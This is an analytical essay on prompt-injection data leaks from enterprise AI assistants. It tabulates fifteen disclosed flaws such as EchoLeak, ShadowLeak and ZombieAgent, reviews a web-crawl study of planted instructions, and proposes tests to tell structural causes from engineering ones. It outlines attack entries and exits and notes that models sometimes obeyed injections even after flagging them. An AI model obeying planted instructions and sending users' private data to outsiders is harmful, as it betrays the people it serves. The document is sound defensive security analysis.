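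Atlassian's customers can block Rovo for individual apps, and those on a newer Enterprise system can also limit it by user group. But on a site with several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat remain available if any of those apps still has Rovo enabled. An administrator who blocks Rovo in the app that holds sensitive tickets may therefore unintentionally leave search and chat available.

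### Are attackers doing this already?

The best count of planted instructions comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They also drew on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for machines on the internet.

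This produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, since articles about injection often quote examples, so the researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample, about eight pages in a million contained a planted instruction, and the sites' own operators had written four-fifths of the instructions.

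Most had nothing to do with stealing data:

| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or make it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Discourage reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several aims. Of the 13 aimed at extracting data, nine targeted the model's standing instructions and only four targeted secrets.

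Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent for small models given plain text and 0.6 per cent for commercial models whose weights are not public. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and still followed it. None of the runs involved a connected mailbox, so they don't measure how easily the same text could be used to steal data.

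The study is good evidence that crude attempts to steal data through public web pages were rare in late 2025, but it is of little use for judging the attacks that should worry a company most. EchoLeak's instructions arrived in a private mailbox, which Common Crawl does not cover, and were deliberately worded to avoid the phrases that such a search looks for. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses disguised instructions, instructions in other languages, and pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. They also cite a Google analysis that found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

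A planted instruction shows an attempt, but proving theft would require showing that an assistant read the instruction, obeyed it, and sent private data to an outsider. The published accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch, ReLeak and the two Rovo attacks identify no customer who lost data. As The Hacker News notes about Rovo, the lack of evidence in two reports doesn't establish that nobody used the flaws.

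"No known exploitation" is fairly reassuring about mass theft, but much less so about espionage. A criminal group stealing from thousands of companies would probably have revealed itself by now, because it would have to sell the data or demand money for it. Someone who wanted one executive's mail would have no reason to do either. The victim would see a normal answer, and the vendor would have to pick out a few odd requests among a great many legitimate ones.

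## What the record across vendors would show if the cause were structural

Researchers have taken data out of assistants made by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Salesforce and Atlassian. The assistants' shared design could be the cause, since the companies have little else in common. But at least three other explanations also predict many leaks across companies, and they have different implications for whether the leaks will end.

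### Four explanations for the same leaks

According to the structural explanation, assistants leak because the model reads everything as a single stream of text, where it can treat a stranger's words as the user's and its next action can send confidential data out. If this is the cause, leaks should appear at companies that share no code and on models from different laboratories. Attackers should find ways around fixes, and new features that contact the outside world should keep creating ways for data to leave, even at a vendor with excellent engineers. Strong evidence against this explanation would be a popular assistant that kept its connectors and its ability to contact the outside world, and did not leak despite years of determined attack.

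People who blame immature engineering can reply that nearly every published attack also needed an ordinary bug, such as an expired domain on an allow-list. Google closed the image leak in some Gemini products but not in Gemini Enterprise. When PromptArmor tested Atlassian's Rovo, it still lacked a rule that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT about nine months earlier. These look like cases where known fixes had not yet spread, which is common in young industries. If immaturity is the cause, flaws should become rarer and harder to find as products age. A good fix should also stop attacks nobody has tried yet, and careful vendors should do much better than careless ones.

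Someone who blames the leaks on vendors' product choices can still accept that models obey instructions planted in the text they read. On this view, an assistant can leak data only if its vendor gives it a way to send data out, and the vendor decides which of those ways are on by default. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat, and its users lost little. If product choice is the cause, leaks should become much rarer wherever the safer settings are on, whichever model the assistant uses.

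The record could also reflect how closely people examine these products. All large software has flaws, and many people look for them in AI assistants because the products are new, famous and hold confidential data. If attention explains the record, the number of reported flaws should follow the number of researchers and the size of the rewards, and an equally famous product without a language model might produce just as long a list under the same scrutiny. Attention can't create the flaws themselves, and vendors have confirmed and repaired most of these, but it can easily create a trend in how many are reported.

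More than one of these explanations can be true. The design could explain why a model followed an outsider's instructions, bad engineering why the data got past a filter, product choices why the data had a way out, and the attention these products receive why anyone found the flaw. The practical question is how much leaks would fall if vendors improved only their engineering, or only their default settings.

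### Why a list of incidents can't decide between them

In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw, though the targets ranged from Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to an agent's stored memory. We would expect a cluster like this if the agents shared a flawed design, but also if several teams happened to be looking for flaws at the same time.

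New features don't settle the question either. Antipov reported the same month that a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks, without a new security check. All four explanations predict security problems after such changes, because a new permission may give data a new way out, new code has more bugs than old code, the vendor chose to release it, and researchers look at new features first.

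Bypassed repairs seem more promising as evidence for a structural cause. ZombieAgent, for example, got past OpenAI's rule about addresses without needing a bug. But attackers also get past repairs that a vendor rushed or kept narrow to preserve a feature, and they do so sooner when more of them are trying.

A little arithmetic shows what is missing. The number of flaws reported in a year is

*R* = *h* × *f*,

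where *h* is the hours that researchers spend looking and *f* is the number of flaws they find per hour. The structural and engineering explanations are both about *f*. The public sees only *R*. If reports double while effort quadruples, then each hour finds half as many flaws as before, and the products have become safer during a year of worse headlines. Nobody publishes *h*.

### Fifteen flaws from six companies

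A table with dates and repairs is still more useful than a list of names. The table below includes the flaws already described that meet three conditions. First, researchers made the flaw public between August 2024 and December 2026. Second, private data left a released assistant because the model followed instructions in something it read. Third, the accounts cited earlier give at least the month when the flaw was reported to the vendor or repaired.

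The second condition excludes attacks that begin with a link (Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and RovoBlast), because even a model that obeyed only its user would have followed the requests those links delivered. The third excludes ChatMate and AgentFlayer, among others. ReLeak has three rows because Microsoft repaired its three exits separately.

A question mark means unknown. Where only a month is available, the number of days is given as the widest range consistent with that month. In the column on earlier repairs, "yes" means the vendor had already tightened the same exit in the same product and the attack got past the change. "New feature" means the exit came with a recently added ability.

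| Flaw and product | Entry | Exit | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | Stage repaired | Bypassed an earlier repair | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI leak | Public channel message | Link | ? | Aug 2024 | ? | ? | No | ? |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, through Teams | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | ? | ? | 2025-32711 |
| Browsing-tool leak, Google Gemini | Search history | Browsing tool | Apr 2025 | 18 Jun 2025 | 49–78 | ? | No | ? |
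| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | Email, invitation or document | Image | May or Jun 2025 | By Nov 2025 | Up to 213 | ? | No | ? |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Email | Browsing tool | 18 Jun 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | 44–53 | Exit | New feature | ? |
| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Pull request | Images, through Camo | ? | By 14 Aug 2025 | ? | Exit | Yes | ? |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Web form | Image | 28 Jul 2025 | ? | ? | Exit | No | ? |
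| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or shared file | Browsing tool | 26 Sep 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 81 | Exit | Yes | ? |
| Font leak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | ? | Font request | 16 Oct 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | 140 | ? | New feature | 2026-24299 |
| File upload, Claude and Claude Cowork | Document | Anthropic's API | Oct 2025 | ? (open in Jan 2026) | Over 60 | ? | No | ? |
| Uploaded-guide attack, Atlassian Rovo | File | Page-opening tool | 23 May 2026 | Open on 5 Aug 2026 | At least 74 | None yet | No | ? |
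| Network bypass, Copilot Cowork | ? | ? | Jun 2026 | By 19 Aug 2026 | Up to 79 | ? | ? | ? |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, through Bing | 29 Jul–20 Aug 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 | 87–109 | ? | Probably | 2026-124115 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Saved file | 29 Jul–20 Aug 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 83–105 | ? | New feature | 2026-124132 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Code sandbox | 29 Jul–20 Aug 2026 | 17 Sep 2026 | 28–50 | ? | ? | 2026-78501 |

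The table includes six companies, counting GitHub under Microsoft and Slack under Salesforce, and their assistants run on models from at least three laboratories, so no single vendor or model is to blame. The table can't exclude many other explanations, because it lists only companies whose products somebody has already broken.

The public accounts identify the repaired stage in four of the fifteen cases, and in all four it is the exit. In none of the fifteen did a vendor announce that it had closed the flaw by making the model stop obeying planted text. A structural cause would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the cells in the repair column are question marks, most of them Microsoft's. Vendors also often retrain their models without linking the improvement to any one report, so the column would rarely show progress in making models resist planted text.

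Six of the fifteen attacks fit the pattern of a leak moving from one exit to another. Two of these certainly got past an earlier repair, and a third probably did, though Microsoft has not said which part of SearchLeak it had fixed. The other three used an ability the vendor had only recently added. Of the remaining nine attacks, six had no known earlier repair of that exit to get past, and three are unclear. The six that fit are weak evidence by themselves, because an attacker can only bypass a repair in a product that researchers have broken before and returned to. All six were against Microsoft or OpenAI products.

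If engineering were maturing quickly, repairs might also be getting faster. Of the ten repairs whose rows have both dates, five certainly came within 90 days, which *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) calls the industry-standard patch window. The font leak certainly took longer, and the other four could fall on either side. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and then 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, a harder problem. Microsoft took 90–150 days to fix EchoLeak, then 140 for the font leak, and then between 28 and 109 for ReLeak. Repairs may be getting faster, but these times are too weak as evidence to rely on.

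The drop from nine flaws in 2025 to five in 2026 is weak evidence that the products are maturing, because the count for the most recent year is always too low. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. If someone reported a flaw in October 2026 and the repair took as long as the font leak's, the flaw would become public around March 2027. The selection rule lowers the 2026 count further, since it removed several link attacks that became public that year.

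All five confirmed CVE numbers are Microsoft's, as its habit of publishing entries would lead one to expect.

### Checking the table against a larger survey

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a survey by Oleg Brodt and colleagues, covers 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It lists eight of them under business assistants, and five of those are in the table above. The table omits Reprompt because that attack started with a link. The other two are an August 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that stole login codes through a malicious email, and a January 2026 attack on Notion AI that took personnel data through an uploaded document. Both would probably qualify for the table if their report or repair dates were known, and Notion would be the seventh company in it.

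The survey omits ShadowLeak and the Gemini browsing-tool leak, although both fall within its period. Each of the two attempts to collect this sort of incident missed cases that the other found, so neither is a full count, and differences of one or two incidents between vendors are not meaningful.

Its dates also don't all mark the same kind of event. Brodt and colleagues give one month per incident. For EchoLeak that is June 2025, when the flaw became public, and for ForcedLeak it is July 2025, when Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce. A chart of incidents by month would therefore mix public disclosures with reports to vendors.

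Even so, eight of the survey's 36 incidents fall in August 2025, compared with an average of one a month over the 36 months it covers. The security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON take place in August. A language model's design doesn't make it leak more in a particular month, so publicity drives when the public hears about incidents. Publicity may also drive much of the yearly growth, from 3 incidents in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 21 in the thirteen months after that.

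Brodt and colleagues also break each attack into stages, such as getting planted text into the context, surviving into later conversations, and spreading to other users. None of the 2023 attacks went through four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, and so did 15 of the 21 later ones. Most of the added stages are things an attacker gains, like a foothold in the assistant's memory, rather than obstacles put up by vendors. The longer attacks therefore show that assistants can do more, but not that breaking in has become harder, which would have supported the engineering explanation.

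### Who finds the flaws, and what nobody publishes

Security companies found 13 of the 15 flaws in the table. Johann Rehberger found the other two, the font leak published on Embrace The Red and the Claude upload route. Four companies, Cato (counting Aim), PromptArmor, Noma and Radware, found 11 of the 15.

Most of these firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to call a flaw severe, general and new, or to call an attack "zero-click" when the victim has to upload a file. They have much less room to invent a flaw, because the vendor can check. The bias therefore affects how they describe flaws more than whether the flaws exist. It also affects which products they attack. Finding a leak in Copilot can attract customers from every company that uses it, while finding one in a little-known assistant for dentists would attract few. The little-known assistant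 may therefore be far less secure without anyone knowing.

The larger problem is that researchers seldom publish their failures. Suppose 20 teams attack a product and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds and publishes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If only five teams try, it is 41 per cent. The product is equally weak in both cases, but it is more than twice as likely to have a published flaw when 20 teams attack it.

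A few failed attacks have been published, such as Rahman and Kim's trials on ChatGPT and the email challenge that Willison described. Both are more informative than another successful attack would have been, because they include the number of attempts. Vendors have the opposite bias, since they choose which of their own tests to publish and can feature favorable results prominently. The two biases don't cancel out, because researchers mostly report on whole products and vendors mostly report on models.

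### SQL injection, and why Britain's cyber agency thinks this is different

SQL injection, an older flaw, shows what a structural cause looks like after it is removed. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command, so a visitor who types a command can have the database run it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command.

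David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that prompt injection can't be cured the way SQL injection can. In SQL, the database engine carries out instructions, while it only stores data or uses it in a query. Engineers can therefore build a barrier between the two. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and that process doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to rank instructions, marking untrusted text and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

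The remaining option is to limit the damage. David C recommends, for example, that a model reading someone's text should keep only that person's privileges, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger may do. David C also suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model, and is sceptical of any claim that a product will "stop" prompt injection.

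The argument gives a good reason to think that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of today's kind of model, but it doesn't show that the failure rate must stay high. People also take in orders and information through the same senses, and a sensible employee can usually tell them apart. A guarantee may also come from outside the model, as in designs like CaMeL, and David C recommends looking for one there.

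Some researchers are trying to change the model itself. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes methods that rotate the embeddings of untrusted text, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. Every token then carries a mark of its origin, instead of one marker at the start of the passage. This is the nearest thing to a parameterised query inside a language model, but the rotated tokens still influence what the model writes next, because otherwise it couldn't summarise them.

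SQL injection persisted for years even though it had a complete fix, so persistence alone doesn't prove that a flaw is structural. By David C's account, researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare on websites. After four years, an observer would have seen unrelated companies affected, developers fixing one page at a time, and new features introducing new holes. Connected assistants show roughly the same pattern now, so the recurrence so far is compatible with a cause that engineers can remove but mostly haven't.

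A class of flaw can also persist after a fix is known. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), SQL injection rose from third place to second, and four SQL injection entries were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. The ranking drew on 39,080 CVE entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). David C and MITRE can both be right, because David C is talking about websites, which seldom get CVE entries, while the catalogue covers published software of every quality, including a great deal written by people who don't know about parameterised queries.

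### Two classes of flaw that did decline

Cross-site scripting tops the same ranking. In this attack, text that one person puts on a web page, such as the title of a photo album, runs as a program in another visitor's browser. Google (2025) still described it as the dominant class of bugs exploited on the web. Yet Google has nearly eliminated it from some of its own products, and its method is the best available model for testing the four explanations.

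According to Google's *Secure by Design*, the web's basic building blocks make it easy to mix code and data. This resembles the complaint about language models. Google responded by building protections into the software frameworks its developers use. Templates automatically convert any inserted text into a harmless form, the build system rejects code that uses dangerous functions, and the browser enforces further rules when the page runs. Developers get these protections by default, even if they know nothing about cross-site scripting.

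Reports of cross-site scripting to Google's reward programme then fell by more than a factor of ten, even as the number of Google's web applications and the size of the rewards grew. Researchers had more applications to attack and more incentive to do so, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the fall. Over three years, Google received an average of fewer than one report a year across all the hundreds of complex applications that had fully adopted the frameworks. Applications weren't randomly assigned to use the frameworks, and Google is evaluating its own work, but this is still far better evidence than any available for connected assistants.

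A structural repair can be narrow. Google's record with scripts didn't prevent GeminiJack, in which the attacker needed only an image.

Memory-safety flaws had a different remedy, a change of programming language. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer decides where data is kept in memory, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite other data. Memory-safe languages rule out most of these mistakes before the program runs. Google (2024) reports that these flaws made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, after the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages. Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20 per cent in 2025.

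The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a small rise in 2023, so their share did not fall just because other flaws became more common. Google says that patching each flaw, making flaws harder to exploit, and searching for them with automated tools had not been enough. Vendors of connected assistants now rely heavily on approaches similar to all three.

Surprisingly, Android improved this much while most of its code was still in the old languages. The reason is that flaws are concentrated in new code, and old code gets safer as people find and fix its mistakes. If the average flaw survives for λ years and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction still present after *t* years is

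e^(−*t*/λ).

With Google's figure of 2.5 years for λ, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of its original flaws, a 7.4-fold reduction. With lifetimes from an academic study of open-source software, the reduction is 3.4-fold.

This is a better argument for the engineering explanation than its supporters usually make. A product that keeps adding features always contains a lot of new code, so it will keep producing flaws at a steady rate even if its engineers are competent and no deeper cause exists. The steady appearance of new exfiltration routes in Copilot and ChatGPT is what we would expect from the formula.

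But flaws in old code become rarer because the code contains a limited number of mistakes, and each repair removes one. There is no similar limit on the wordings that might fool a model. If the structural explanation is right, a vendor that stopped adding features would find that its filters and sandboxes improved with age, but new wordings would still fool its model. Nobody has tested this, because no major vendor has stopped adding features.

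Using Rust greatly reduced memory-safety flaws in Android's new code. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, so the ratio could be far off, but it would still be very large. The team caught that flaw before release, and one of Android's older protections would have made it unexploitable anyway, so those protections were still useful.

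Rust also let Android's engineers work faster. Changes written in it spent about 25 per cent less time in review, and the team had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The designs that would remove the cause of exfiltration flaws in connected assistants currently make the assistants finish fewer tasks, so a vendor that adopted them would have to sell a visibly worse product. This difference in incentives may matter more than any technical difference.

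In all three older cases the cause was structural, and engineers still found a way to remove it, so a structural cause isn't necessarily permanent. These cases also suggest that if the cause is structural, flaws should become less common in products that adopt a new design but not in those that keep the old one, even though people keep attacking both.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

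Four tests would do much more than another year of incidents. The table gives the result that each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Test | Structural cause | Immature engineering | Product choice | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacks on every vendor | Every model obeys some adapted attacks | Wide gaps, with the best vendors near zero | Leaks follow settings more than models | Obscure products do no better than famous ones |
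| Equal effort every year | Successes per hour level off above zero | Successes per hour keep falling | They fall when default settings change | They stay flat while public reports rise |
| Time from repair to bypass | Stays short while the exit is open | Grows as products age | Depends on whether the vendor removed the exit | Shrinks as more people look |
| Exits open, then closed | Leaks stop, obedience continues | Leaks fall, but less as bugs disappear | Leaks stop | No clear prediction |

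Running the same attacks against every vendor's assistant is the easiest test to start. Gray Swan and PromptArmor already do something similar for models, but customers buy a whole assistant, with its filters, its connectors and the routes by which data can leave. Testers would connect each assistant to the same invented company's mailboxes, files and secrets, and plant the same attack texts there. They would need one fixed set of attacks for comparison and a second set adapted to each assistant, because a vendor may have trained on the fixed set.

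Comparing leak rates reliably requires more attempts than most published tests include. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between an assistant that leaks 2 per cent of the time and one that leaks 5 per cent, testers would need about 590 independent attempts on each. Sending the same email 590 times wouldn't meet that requirement, because the attempts would share the same strengths and weaknesses.

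A team that tested the products with equal effort every year would supply the missing *h*. It would get the same annual budget of skilled hours and computing power, and would have to publish its failed attacks. AI agents complicate this because a good attacking agent finds more in an hour than last year's did. The team could therefore measure the products with one frozen set of tools and measure the danger customers face with a current set. If the frozen tools find less each year while the current ones find as much as before, the products are improving and the attackers are keeping up.

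The time from repair to bypass can already be partly measured. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, and Radware reported ZombieAgent 47 to 56 days later, on 26 September. Microsoft published its SearchLeak entry on 4 June 2026, and Cato reported the ReLeak attacks, one of which used Bing, 55 to 77 days after that. Both intervals are about two months, but they cover only repairs that somebody bypassed, so they don't show how long repairs typically last. A fair measure would include every repair. It would count repairs that still hold as having lasted "at least this long", as medical researchers do with patients still alive at the end of a trial, and record how hard anyone had tried to break them.

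The last test switches one product's exits on and off. The chance of a leak is

*L* = *o* × *x*,

where *o* is the chance that the model obeys the planted text and *x* is the chance that data then gets out. If *o* is 20 per cent and *x* is 50 per cent, the assistant leaks 10 per cent of the time. A vendor that cuts *x* to 5 per cent can announce a tenfold improvement while the model obeys strangers exactly as often as before. Then a new feature arrives, *x* goes back up, and the flaw returns. Testers should therefore record every attempt the model makes to send data, including the ones that ordinary code blocks.

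ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode would suit this test, since the same account can run the same tasks with the mode on and off. Comparing customers who chose the mode with those who didn't would be much less useful, because cautious companies differ in other ways. Testers would also have to monitor the receiving server, because a setting may block less than its label suggests, as PromptArmor found with Rovo.

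Blocking the routes by which data can leave can show how much safer a vendor could make its product right away by changing a setting, and how many fewer tasks the assistant would finish. It can't show whether the cause is structural or a product choice, because the leaks would be expected to stop in either case. Vendors could run this test on their own products this month. Outsiders would need their help, because a request that leaves the vendor's servers but never reaches its destination is visible only in the vendor's logs.
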